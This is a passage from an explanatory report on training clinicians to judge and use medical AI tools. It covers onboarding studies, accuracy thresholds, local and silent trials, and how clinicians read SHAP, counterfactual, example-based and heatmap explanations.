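The calculation has three weaknesses. It gives one instruction for the whole group, so a doctor who ignores the AI on all portable films loses its help on any of the 4 that the doctor gets wrong but the AI may get right. Twenty films is also a small sample, and an AI that got 10 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Finally, the simple version counts all errors equally, though Mozannar and colleagues define the gain more generally, so a hospital could give a missed collapsed lung more weight than a false alarm.

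Once the program has found a region, a large language model (LLM) writes a summary of it from captions for 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside. The program then finds the outside case that fits the summary best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the LLM rewrites the summary with those two cases added. In one example, the region consisted of night-time pictures of motorways without cars. The first summary mentioned night and motorways but left out the absence of cars. After the program found a picture of a busy city street at night, the LLM added the missing detail.

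In the last stage, the teaching, users first try a few cases alone and read a card similar to a model card, which gives the AI's accuracy overall and for certain groups of cases, alongside the average person's accuracy. For each region, they answer an example with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, the description of the region, how well people and the AI perform there, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeat the examples they got wrong.

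### Traffic lights and multiple-choice questions

Mozannar and colleagues tried IntegrAI on two tasks with people recruited through Prolific, another website for paid studies. In the first, participants judged whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light. The researchers collected decisions from 25 people, which gave them 400 images with both aided and unaided answers. They trained further models on these to predict what people would have decided on the remaining images, then searched for ten regions.

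The main experiment had 200 new participants in four groups of 50. One group worked both alone and with the AI. Another took the IntegrAI tutorial, then worked with and without on-screen recommendations about when to use the AI. A third took a comparison tutorial with practice and feedback, but without the descriptions of regions. The fourth had only the recommendations. Each person judged 20 images per condition.

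The second task used multiple-choice questions on subjects from marketing to anatomy, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, the LLM then behind ChatGPT. The researchers kept the same design but dropped the comparison tutorial to save money. Each group apparently again had 50 people, and each person answered 15 questions per condition.

| Condition | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on multiple choice |
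|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after the IntegrAI tutorial | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after the tutorial and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, after the comparison tutorial | 80.4% | not tested |

The tutorial raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without it (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), though the paper's introduction gives the improvement as 5.2%. Participants who took the tutorial spent about 6 seconds per image instead of 8. Everyone who used the AI had read the card of basic facts about it, so the gain came from the lessons.

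It is less certain that the rules themselves produced IntegrAI's result. The comparison tutorial raised accuracy to 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement over no tutorial. But that is only 2.2 points below IntegrAI's result, and chance could easily produce such a gap with groups of this size. Some of the rules were also very vague. One rule described its region as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which covers most of what a driver sees. It is hard to believe that anyone used that description to decide when to trust the AI. People may have learned more from the examples and feedback, or from looking through the galleries.

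The tutorial made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Recommendations without a tutorial appeared to do harm, lowering accuracy by about 5 points and adding 6 seconds per question. The drop in accuracy may be due to chance, since the p-value after correction was 0.101, and on traffic lights the group with recommendations alone did slightly better than the group without them. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* nevertheless reported without qualification that such advice makes people perform worse, and quoted Mozannar's suggestion that it confuses them and that people dislike being told what to do.

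Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why the tutorial helped on only one task. First, GPT-3.5's explanations often showed that it was unsure, for instance by stating that a question lacked information, and users could notice this without training. Second, people and the AI were almost equally accurate on traffic lights, so a person who knew which of them to trust on a given image had a lot to gain. On the questions, the AI was 20 points more accurate, so following it most of the time was already a good policy.

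The subject matter may also have affected the results. The regions in the second task were mostly school and university subjects, such as sociology or mathematics. People have a fair idea which of these they are bad at, so they may already have been asking the AI for help where they needed it before any lesson. Few people know in advance what makes a blurred street scene difficult for a computer. If this explanation is right, lessons of this kind should help most when the tool's weaknesses are hard to guess and the clinician is about as good as the tool, though two experiments are too few to establish this.

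### What it would take to do this with clinicians

None of these participants were working as clinicians with patients, which matters for the method as well as the results. IntegrAI requires data on the decisions of the people it will teach, so doctors would have to read similar cases with and without the tool, for conditions where the correct diagnosis eventually becomes known. Doctors' time is expensive, and according to MIT News, Mozannar considers a shortage of data the method's main limitation. The traffic-light study filled gaps in its data with a model's guesses about what its volunteers would have done, but that would be harder to defend in a hospital.

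Doctors also differ in skill, so a rule calculated from the average doctor can be wrong for some of them. On the 20 portable films, where the AI is right 10 times, an expert might be right 19 times and a first-year trainee only 8. The expert should ignore the AI, but the trainee would do slightly better to follow it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest tailoring the lessons to the individual, which would require still more data from each person.

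Radiologists have begun to ask for something similar. An article by Pesapane and colleagues in *European Radiology*, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, recommends structured training on common AI failures and teaching based on cases where the reader and the AI disagreed. It also recommends that radiologists record their own impression of each scan before they see the AI's. A department that did this routinely would collect much of the data that IntegrAI needs. Researchers have also built tutorials for radiologists around CT cases that an AI tool got wrong, though they chose the cases in other ways.

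### When the model changes

A lesson about where a tool fails describes only one version of that tool. Suppose the developers retrain the X-ray tool and it now gets 18 of the 20 portable films right instead of 10. A doctor who remembers the old rule and ignores the tool on these films will make 4 errors, while one who follows the tool will make 2. Ignoring the tool gave the doctor 6 more correct answers before the retraining, but now gives 2 fewer.

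The opposite change is more dangerous, because an update can introduce mistakes where clinicians have learned to expect none. For example, on a set of 1,000 films, an update might correct 75 old mistakes but make 45 new ones on films that the old version read correctly. The number of films read correctly would rise from 900 to 930, which would look like a clear improvement. But clinicians who rely on the tool for films like those 45 would have no reason to check them more carefully than before.

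Bansal and colleagues measure this problem by backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, it is 855 out of 900, or 95%. They cite their own earlier experiment, in which people and AI together performed worse after an update to a more accurate but incompatible model. They recommend that developers train updates to avoid new errors where users have learned to trust the system, which may mean a smaller improvement in accuracy.

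Updates are also the best argument for producing lessons automatically. MIT News quotes Mozannar as saying that training has to evolve because the model's abilities and the user's view of it both keep changing. After an update, developers could run IntegrAI again and reuse the doctors' unaided answers, which do not depend on the AI. But they would need to measure the doctors' habits again, because those habits would now include whatever the last tutorial had taught. Mozannar and colleagues tested people only in the session where they learned the rules, so their experiments do not show how readily users give up a rule that is out of date. At the very least, a tutorial should name the version of the tool it describes, as the Model Facts label does, so that clinicians can tell when its warnings no longer apply.

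## A tutorial on AI basics tried with therapists and students in 2024

The volunteers in the traffic-light study learned when to follow an AI that somebody else had chosen, but clinicians often have to decide first whether a tool is good enough to use. Lee and colleagues, at a university and a hospital in Singapore, asked 16 people about this during a tutorial on a tool that assesses stroke patients' movements. Ten were physiotherapists or occupational therapists who had worked with stroke patients. The others were a speech therapist, a medical social worker and four students of medicine, nursing and therapy. Each interview was a video call lasting 60 to 80 minutes.

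### From the clinical purpose to the F1-scores

The tutorial began with the tool's purpose. Therapists prescribe exercises to stroke patients and see them at intervals, with few measurements of how they are moving. The tool estimates a patient's joint positions from a camera or wearable sensors. It then assesses whether the patient achieves the full range of motion, whether the movement is smooth, and whether the patient compensates, for instance by raising a shoulder to lift a weak arm.

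The next slide covered inputs, outputs and training. Software turns the joint positions into measurements, such as how far the elbow bends. During training, the model receives these measurements and a therapist's judgment of each exercise, and it learns to reproduce the judgments as closely as possible. The presenter described a new patient whose elbow angle, shoulder height and trembling were all close to normal, for whom the tool's outputs were "full range", "smooth" and "no compensation". Participants then guessed the three outputs for another case from its measurements.

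The tutorial then covered the data. Fifteen stroke survivors had each performed an exercise ten times with the affected side of the body and ten times with the other, for a total of 300 samples. One therapist with five years' experience in stroke rehabilitation had labelled them all. The presenter explained true and false positives and negatives, then gave the tool's F1-scores: 82% for range of motion, 79% for smoothness and 77% for compensation. According to the script, the tool's assessments matched the therapist's about as well as a second therapist's did. The tutorial ended with three ways of explaining an AI's output, which participants ranked for usefulness.

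This is a reasonable introduction to how such a tool works, and it covers much of what a model card would. Its one large gap is that the script doesn't mention any kind of patient or movement that the tool tends to get wrong, which was among the first things the Google pathologists had asked about.

The 300 samples also provide less evidence than 300 independent samples would, because ten repetitions by the same person look much alike. A model trained on some of a patient's repetitions could do well on the rest by recognising the patient. Lee and colleagues avoided this by training on 14 patients, testing on the remaining one, and repeating the process for each patient. The scores are therefore a fair test of how the model performs on new patients, although they come from only 15 people. Several participants wanted a better balance of men and women, a wider range of ages, and more detail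 on the severity of each stroke.

### What the guessing test measured

Each output had two possible answers, so people who tossed a coin would get half of them right on average.

| Outputs guessed correctly | Participants | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 2 |
| Two | 9 | 6 |
| One | 2 | 6 |
| None | 2 | 2 |

The 16 participants got 29 of 48 guesses right, compared with an average of 24 expected by chance. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence that participants understood the tool.

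The study gives two different scores for one occupational therapist, which affects this calculation. The main text gives her no correct guesses, while a table in the appendix gives her three. If the appendix were right, the total would be 32, which tossing coins would reach only about one time in 70. The zero is probably correct, because the correlation Lee and colleagues report between test scores and experience with technology can be reproduced only if she scored zero.

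That correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.31, p = 0.23), so experience with technology didn't predict who would do well. The same therapist had the highest rating for experience, at 6.2 out of 7. The participant with the lowest, 3.2, guessed all three outputs. The study doesn't support excusing keener users of technology from training, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

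Even a higher score would have been hard to credit to the tutorial. Nobody took the test beforehand, so we can't tell how much participants learned. Therapists could also answer by using their own clinical judgment to decide from the measurements whether the movement was normal. To measure understanding of the tool rather than the task, the test would need cases in which the tool's answer differs from a good therapist's. Participants also guessed the outputs before seeing the slides on data and errors, so their guesses couldn't show whether they understood those slides. Two participants asked how to read the table of true and false positives, and even people who had guessed every output correctly later asked for clarification.

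### How good is good enough

Lee and colleagues had expected health professionals to be able to name a minimum score for using the tool once they knew its scores and the comparison with a second therapist, but most found this difficult. Three people said 80%, two said 85% and four said 90%, though one of those four did not know whether 90% was possible. The tool would meet the 80% minimum only for range of motion, and it would not meet the 85% or 90% minimum for anything.

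Their difficulty was reasonable, because an F1-score does not show how often a tool will miss incorrect movements or how many of its alarms will be false. A tool with an F1-score of 82% might miss 1 in every 100 incorrect movements, with about 30% of its alarms false. Another with the same score might miss 30 in every 100 and raise almost no false alarms. A therapist could sensibly accept one and reject the other.

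The speech therapist said the minimum depends on how the tool is used. She thought 70% to 80% might be enough for a reference tool, since therapists would make the final assessment, but wanted at least 95% from one working independently. German surgeons drew a similar distinction in a 2022 survey, *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*. About 65% wanted AI used for screening to perform at least as well as a specialist with 10 to 15 years' experience, and the surgeons set stricter standards for AI that supports treatment decisions.

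The lower figure for a reference tool assumes that the therapist will catch its mistakes, which the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment often failed to do. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built this problem into a simple model:

Error rate = share of advice followed × share of advice that is wrong

In the model, a novice nurse with a difficult task follows about 94% of the advice from a tool that is 89% accurate, so the error rate is about 10% (0.94 × 0.11). With a tool that is 75% accurate, in the middle of the speech therapist's range, the error rate would be about 22%. For a nurse with ten years' experience and an easy task, the model gives an error rate of 10% when the tool is about 81% accurate.

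These numbers illustrate the reasoning and shouldn't be used as standards. Tajima calibrated the model on online workers predicting the results of speed dates, and chose the effects of experience and difficulty based on theory. The main version also assumes that nurses are always right when they ignore the tool. Still, the model shows why one minimum score can't suit every user.

### Comparing the tool with people

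Several participants wanted a human benchmark, such as how closely therapists agree with one another. Two earlier papers, apparently based on the same 15 patients, contain such figures. *Designing Personalized Interaction of a Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Rehabilitation Therapy* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020) compared two therapists' verdicts and found an average F1-score of 76%, ranging from 73% to 81% across three exercises. A related model scored 81%. In *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020), seven therapists watched videos of the patients. Their agreement was 66% with the video alone and 71% when they also saw a tool's predictions and analysis.

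Given these figures, a minimum of 90% requires the tool to match one therapist far more closely than other therapists do. The comparison is rough because the video study scored movements on a three-point scale, while the tutorial described yes-or-no outputs. The tutorial would probably have been more helpful if its script had given the second therapist's score next to the tool's and explained its implications.

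A benchmark of this kind also favours the tool. The model learned from one therapist's labels, so it scores well by reproducing that therapist's habits, which a second therapist may not share. If the first therapist tends to overlook a slightly raised shoulder, the tool will learn to miss it too, and may then outscore a colleague who notices it. Agreement with one therapist therefore can't show who was right. One participant asked about possible bias in the labels. Labels agreed by several therapists or a later outcome, such as whether the patient regained the use of the arm, would be a better reference standard.

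People may also hold software to a stricter standard than they hold each other. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen radiology department that spent almost a year preparing to use a tool for diagnosing knee arthritis. The tool was wrong about the first patient, and team members were surprised at how sceptical they became. In an informal poll, 44 staff members would accept an average error rate of 11.3% from humans in these cases, but only 6.8% from AI. In earlier testing, the tool had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10% to 14%.

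The staff had set an error limit for the AI that their own profession did not meet. A stricter limit for AI can be reasonable, since most approved tools cannot learn from their mistakes and will repeat them on similar films. But a tool with a 13% error rate has about a one in eight chance of getting any given patient wrong, including the first. The department therefore learned almost nothing new from that single mistake, and a tutorial that gave the human and AI error rates together might have prepared staff for it.

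### What participants wanted besides a score

Participants asked for results on the cases they found difficult themselves, including muscle stiffness, fine finger movements and compensation around the shoulder blade. One asked about borderline cases. Others asked what would happen if the camera were somewhere else or another person walked into view. A therapist could act on the answers to these questions by checking the tool's output more carefully or moving the camera.

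They also wanted to hear about practical benefits, such as how much time the tool saves, whether a therapist decides better with it than alone, and whether patients recover better. For most medical AI, nobody knows whether it has these benefits. Researchers have tested only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices cleared in the United States on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of the devices had links to registered prospective trials, meaning studies planned before the results came in. To be accurate, a tutorial will often have to leave the question of benefit open.

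Some participants would trust a tool more if colleagues at several hospitals had tested it, because therapists' training and hospitals' habits differ. Others wanted periodic audits of the tool and of whether therapists were using it correctly. Many of these requests resemble the checks that Bobbi Pritt, who chairs clinical microbiology at the Mayo Clinic, describes in an interview by Allerton (2026), *Is Your AI Tool Clinically Ready?* Pritt first asks what problem the tool is meant to solve, then looks for tests on independent and representative data, checks performance with different scanners and laboratory systems, and asks whether the tool fits the existing workflow. If it fails on these points, Pritt treats it as a research tool. Health professionals may therefore be better at asking the right questions about whether a tool is ready than at choosing a percentage.

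### What a local trial can establish

The other common request was for a trial period. Like the Google pathologists, participants compared this to getting to know a colleague. A trial can quickly expose practical faults, such as a camera that loses track of the patient's elbow, but measuring accuracy takes much longer.

Suppose a clinic tries the tool on 50 patients and it is right about 45 of them. Its observed accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy, over all the patients it might ever assess, could be between about 78% and 97%. The usual way to find this range is the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer* (2026) used for its own results. If the true accuracy were 78%, only about 2.5% of 50-patient trials would produce 45 or more correct answers. If it were 97%, about the same share would produce 45 or fewer. The method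 excludes values outside the range because they are too hard to reconcile with the observed result.

| Cases in the trial | Correct | Plausible true accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

The range for 50 cases includes 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, so the clinic could not tell from the trial whether the tool met any of the minimum scores participants had named. A bad tool would be easier to identify. If only 30 of the 50 answers were right, the range would be about 45% to 74%, and the clinic could reject the tool with some confidence.

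First impressions are even less reliable. A tool that is right 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of getting all of its first ten cases right, and a therapist who saw this might conclude that the tool hardly ever fails.

A small trial provides the least information about the difficult cases that participants asked about. If 10 of the 50 patients are borderline and the tool is right about 9 of them, its true accuracy on borderline patients could be from about 56% to almost 100%. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), on software for prostate biopsies, recommends that laboratories deliberately include borderline and poor-quality slides in their tests. Its own test set had only four cancers in grade group 1, and even a perfect result on four cases would be compatible with a true accuracy of 40%.

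Rare diseases cause the same problem, because only patients who have the disease count towards a tool's sensitivity. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program for Assessing the Depth of Early Gastric Cancer* (2026) expected a sensitivity of 85% and calculated that it needed at least 68 cancers of the relevant type to be confident that the true figure exceeded 75%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, that would mean testing about 1,360 people. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* (2025), a Dutch study of a tool for finding broken bones, planned for 1,000 X-rays of each body part, of which about 150 would show a fracture.

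All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Fifty recordings from five patients would provide much less evidence than one recording from each of fifty patients, just as the tutorial's 300 samples were evidence about only 15 people. Published trials do not always account for this. *The silent trial* (2022) acknowledges that its researchers treated repeated scans of the same kidney as independent samples.

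### Silent trials, and who decides

A hospital can safely collect larger numbers by running the tool on real patients without showing clinicians its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), British researchers did this with a chest X-ray tool and later compared the hidden outputs with the patients' records. There is no agreed way to run such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the scoping review found huge variation in methods and measures of success.

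A silent trial tests the tool with the hospital's own scanners and patients, but because nobody sees the advice, it can't show whether clinicians would follow it when it is wrong. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) comes closer to what the therapists in Singapore had asked for. Four clinicians who had not helped to develop a stroke assessment tool took a one-hour orientation, then each reviewed 100 of its assessments. The researchers recorded the time taken, how far each clinician agreed with the tool, and whether they would be willing to adopt it. Because all four took the orientation, the study can't isolate its effect.

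One participant in Singapore wanted to check whether the tool's outputs resembled what therapists would think. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a synthesis of interview studies, found that many people judge an AI's credibility this way. In a trial, checking for such agreement is less informative than having clinicians write down their own assessment first, then counting how often the clinician and the tool were each right when they disagreed. Someone else must establish the correct answer for this comparison to work.

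It also helps to decide what counts as success before the results arrive. Otherwise, a department that has already paid for a tool may decide afterwards that 84% is good enough. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Geneva University Hospitals does this. Each project has a plan that sets out the expected results, and the tool is approved for routine use only after validation. One of the hospital's tools, which looks for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, found every infected slide in an internal test on 103 slides. It then processed about 6,000 more as a trial version before the hospital completed its validation. The longer run was useful because the first test was small. If, for example, 20 of the 103 slides had been infected, finding all 20 would still have been consistent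 with a true sensitivity of about 83%.

In Geneva, the pathologists who use a tool in daily practice first encounter it after validation and training. Other pathologists help to define what it should do and test early versions. Under this arrangement, users don't each have to come up with a minimum score, which the Singapore interviews suggest is a good thing. They still need to know who approved the tool and on what evidence. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* and found that trust depended on local validation, transparency, the institution's endorsement and clear accountability. These are stated attitudes, and an endorsement could make people trust a poor tool as easily as a good one. A tutorial can guard against that by stating how many local cases the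 approval was based on and which kinds of patient were too few to judge the tool's performance.

The participants who asked for audits recognised that approval also needs renewing. The prostate software study recommends repeating local tests after material changes, including changes to staining or scanners. It is unclear how often hospitals do this kind of retesting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of medical AI after its release, found many calls for monitoring but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor their tools, adapt them or take them out of use.

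## Teaching clinicians to read an AI tool's explanations

The last part of the Singapore tutorial covered explanation methods, which are techniques for showing why a model gave a particular output. The stroke tool uses a neural network, whose calculations are too long and complex for a therapist to follow directly, so Lee and colleagues taught participants to read three kinds of explanation that developers can add to such a model.

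### Feature importance

A feature importance explanation shows which measurements most affected a model's output. Lee and colleagues computed it with SHAP, a widely used method. Roughly, SHAP compares the model's output with and without a measurement, repeats this with many combinations of the other measurements, and averages the differences. The scores add up to the gap between this patient's result and the model's average result. Suppose the tool gives patients an average 40% chance of compensating for a weak arm, and gives one patient 85%. SHAP might attribute 30 points of the gap to a raised shoulder and 20 to a leaning trunk, then subtract 5 for a normal elbow angle.

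The tutorial showed the scores as a bar chart. It also plotted the three most important measurements for the patient's affected and unaffected sides together, because therapists compare the two sides anyway. Most participants followed the idea, but three therapists asked how to read the bar chart, including what the red and blue bars and the numbers meant. (In a standard SHAP chart, red bars push the output up and blue bars push it down.)

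Someone who reads the chart correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion, because the scores describe the model, not the disease. If the shoulder and trunk usually move together, the model may use one and almost ignore the other, though both matter to a therapist. Two models can also use different features to predict the same thing. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert group, convened by the UK's medicines regulator, that examined three models of heart attack risk built from the same artificial patient records. Rheumatoid arthritis ranked third in importance in one model and weight ranked third in another, but each was outside the top five in the other two models. Part of the difference may come from the ranking methods, which also varied between models.

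### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the tool to give the opposite output. In the tutorial's example, the tool detected compensation but would have reported none if the patient's greatest backward lean at the shoulder had fallen to 0.35 on the tool's scale. To find such changes, a program makes many altered copies of the patient's measurements, keeps those that reverse the output with small changes, then combines and alters them again. Lee and colleagues let the program change only the measurements that SHAP had marked as important, and only within the range of normal movements, to avoid impossible changes.

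One physiotherapist compared this to working out why a client can't get into the correct position. But four participants could not see how to use a counterfactual to check an output, which the script had not explained. One way is to check how close the case is to the tool's dividing line. If the patient's lean was 0.36, a slight error in the camera's estimate could have produced the result, so the therapist should give it little weight. If the lean was 0.80, measurement error is a less likely cause.

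Clinicians can easily mistake a counterfactual for treatment advice. One therapist liked these explanations because they show "what we want to achieve for our patient". But a strap that held the shoulder in place would lower the number even if the arm had not recovered. In the heart attack example, the changes that would have moved one patient from high to low risk included being younger. The British experts pointed out that nobody can change a patient's age or much of their medical history.

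A single threshold also gives the reader little information about the values on either side of it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with "interval" counterfactuals, which give a range. Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than they did with no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from people. The added reliance could include relying on the AI's mistakes.

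### Similar examples

An example-based explanation shows the earlier cases that most resemble the present one, along with the tool's output and the correct label for each. Lee and colleagues measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two sets of measurements regardless of their overall size. For example, a patient whose shoulder rises 2 cm and whose trunk leans 3 cm would perfectly match one with 4 cm and 6 cm on those two measurements, even if one case were mild and the other severe.

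The tutorial also included a map that placed similar cases close together. Principal component analysis produced the map by combining the many measurements into two new ones that kept as much of the variation as possible. One physiotherapist asked what the axes meant, but they have no simple meaning because each is a mixture of many measurements. Two cases can also be close together on the map but differ in something that the method discarded.

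According to the script, the map showed which patients the AI model treated as similar. This is probably an overstatement, because the researchers describe calculating similarity from the movement measurements, not from the neural network's internal workings. The model can therefore give opposite outputs for patients who are next to each other on the map.

Most participants found the examples easier to understand than the other explanations. They mainly asked how the software chose the examples, and one wondered whether the colour of a patient's clothes would affect the choice. Some doubted that there would be enough relevant cases, because stroke survivors differ so much. The data included only 15 patients, so even the closest match may be a poor one.

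### Which explanations participants preferred

Participants ranked the three methods twice, once for onboarding and once for decision support. The table shows each method's share of the rankings.

| Use and group | Similar examples | Counterfactuals | Feature importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding, stroke therapists (10) | 36.7% | 35.0% | 28.3% |
| Onboarding, others (6) | 39.5% | 26.3% | 34.2% |
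| Decision support, stroke therapists (10) | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| Decision support, others (6) | 44.4% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

Both groups ranked examples first for onboarding, though the therapists did so only narrowly. The therapists' percentages fit a system of three points for first place, two for second and one for third. If Lee and colleagues scored the rankings this way, examples got 22 points and counterfactuals 21, so a single therapist could have reversed the order by swapping the two. Half of the 16 participants gave the same ranking for onboarding and decision support. Among the rest, one wanted a brief check of the tool's correctness during onboarding, and another wanted help with a specific patient during decision support.

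The explanation people prefer may not be the one that leads to better decisions. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, measured reliance in a stroke assessment task with seven therapists and ten laypeople. Both groups relied too much on wrong outputs, but 21% less with counterfactuals than with explanations that highlighted important features. The therapists' F1-score fell by 2.8 points with counterfactuals and by 8.6 points with highlighted features. Seven therapists are too few for a firm conclusion, but counterfactuals, which participants in the interviews found hard to use, may be among the more useful explanations to teach.

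In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) propose letting clinicians explore examples during onboarding, with the aim of reducing reliance on wrong AI outputs.

### The husky in the snow

The tutorial introduced the subject with a photograph of a dog. A model had identified the dog as a Siberian husky. The explanation showed that the model had relied on the snow in the picture, so it might well fail to recognize a husky on a beach.

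The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), though there the snow had the opposite effect. They trained a model on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the model learned to call an animal in the snow a wolf. They explained its outputs with a method called LIME, which alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. In a test with 27 people trained in machine learning, more noticed the snow and fewer trusted the model after seeing the explanations. Because LIME's alterations are random, its explanation can differ from one run to the next, so Alattal and colleagues ran it 20 times for each patient.

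In the tutorial's version, the model gave a right answer for a bad reason. That is strong evidence against using the model elsewhere, though it does not prove that any particular answer is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise separate trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and suggest judging a model by its explanations for a representative set of cases. They asked people with no knowledge of machine learning to choose between two models that classified text. The model that scored higher in testing (94% against 88.6%) had learned quirks of its data and did worse in real use. Explanations helped people choose the better model. This is probably the best argument for teaching clinicians to read explanations, because a hospital deciding whether a tool is ready could find a fault that doesn't show up in the accuracy figures.

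### Bad explanations that clinicians missed

The snow is easy to spot as a fault because everyone knows it isn't part of the dog. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would spot a similar fault in a medical tool. Their randomised trial gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

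Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six used predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

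| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that gain may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and was surprised that participants did not act on them.

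One possible reason is that a heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it found. On a chest X-ray the ribs lie across the lungs, so a coloured patch could mark either. Many participants also had no reason to be suspicious, because two-thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A lesson could have told them this, but the trial compared clinicians with and without heatmaps, so it can't show whether teaching them to read heatmaps would have helped. The trial was also a web survey, so no patient's care was at stake.

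Heatmaps did badly again in a small German survey. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students, about five of them students, to rate eight kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. Heatmaps scored 2.73 for understandability, lower than the 3.24 for no explanation. The favourite was a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report, at 4.18.

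The participants also saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Overall, half of them trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Even with the favourite kind of explanation, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were incorrect and another 20% were partly incorrect. These results suggest that clinicians can find an explanation clear and still accept a wrong answer. However, the survey used too few cases to establish which explanation is safest, and it does not report how the participants would have diagnosed the same images without AI.

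One of the survey's sample screens would make a good teaching case. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, the loss of air from part of the lung. The report beneath it describes a small pneumothorax, which is air trapped outside the lung, and does not mention atelectasis. A clinician who compares the two can see that the explanation does not support the diagnosis.

### A sensible explanation for a wrong answer

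Other errors come with explanations that contain no such clue and look as reasonable as the German cardiologists' charts. In one case the British expert group examined, a neural network rated two artificial patients as at high risk of a heart attack, each with 97% confidence, but one was not in the high-risk group. The explanation for that patient listed an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and high weight. The experts considered these reasons clinically valid, so checking them against medical knowledge would only have made the wrong answer more convincing.

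*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Citing this paper, Mozannar and colleagues say that explanations don't let people verify the AI's answer, which is one reason they chose to teach people where an AI fails instead.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians each. Explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence in the diagnosis, though they often added mental effort. In one tutorial study, however, radiologists trusted the tool less after explanations. If clinicians become more confident without getting better at spotting errors, explanations could make over-reliance worse.

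### Evidence that clinicians can check

A more promising approach is to point clinicians to evidence they can judge for themselves. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. So the team showed three clinicians the tool's predictions for real infants, each time after the clinicians had made their own decision about care.

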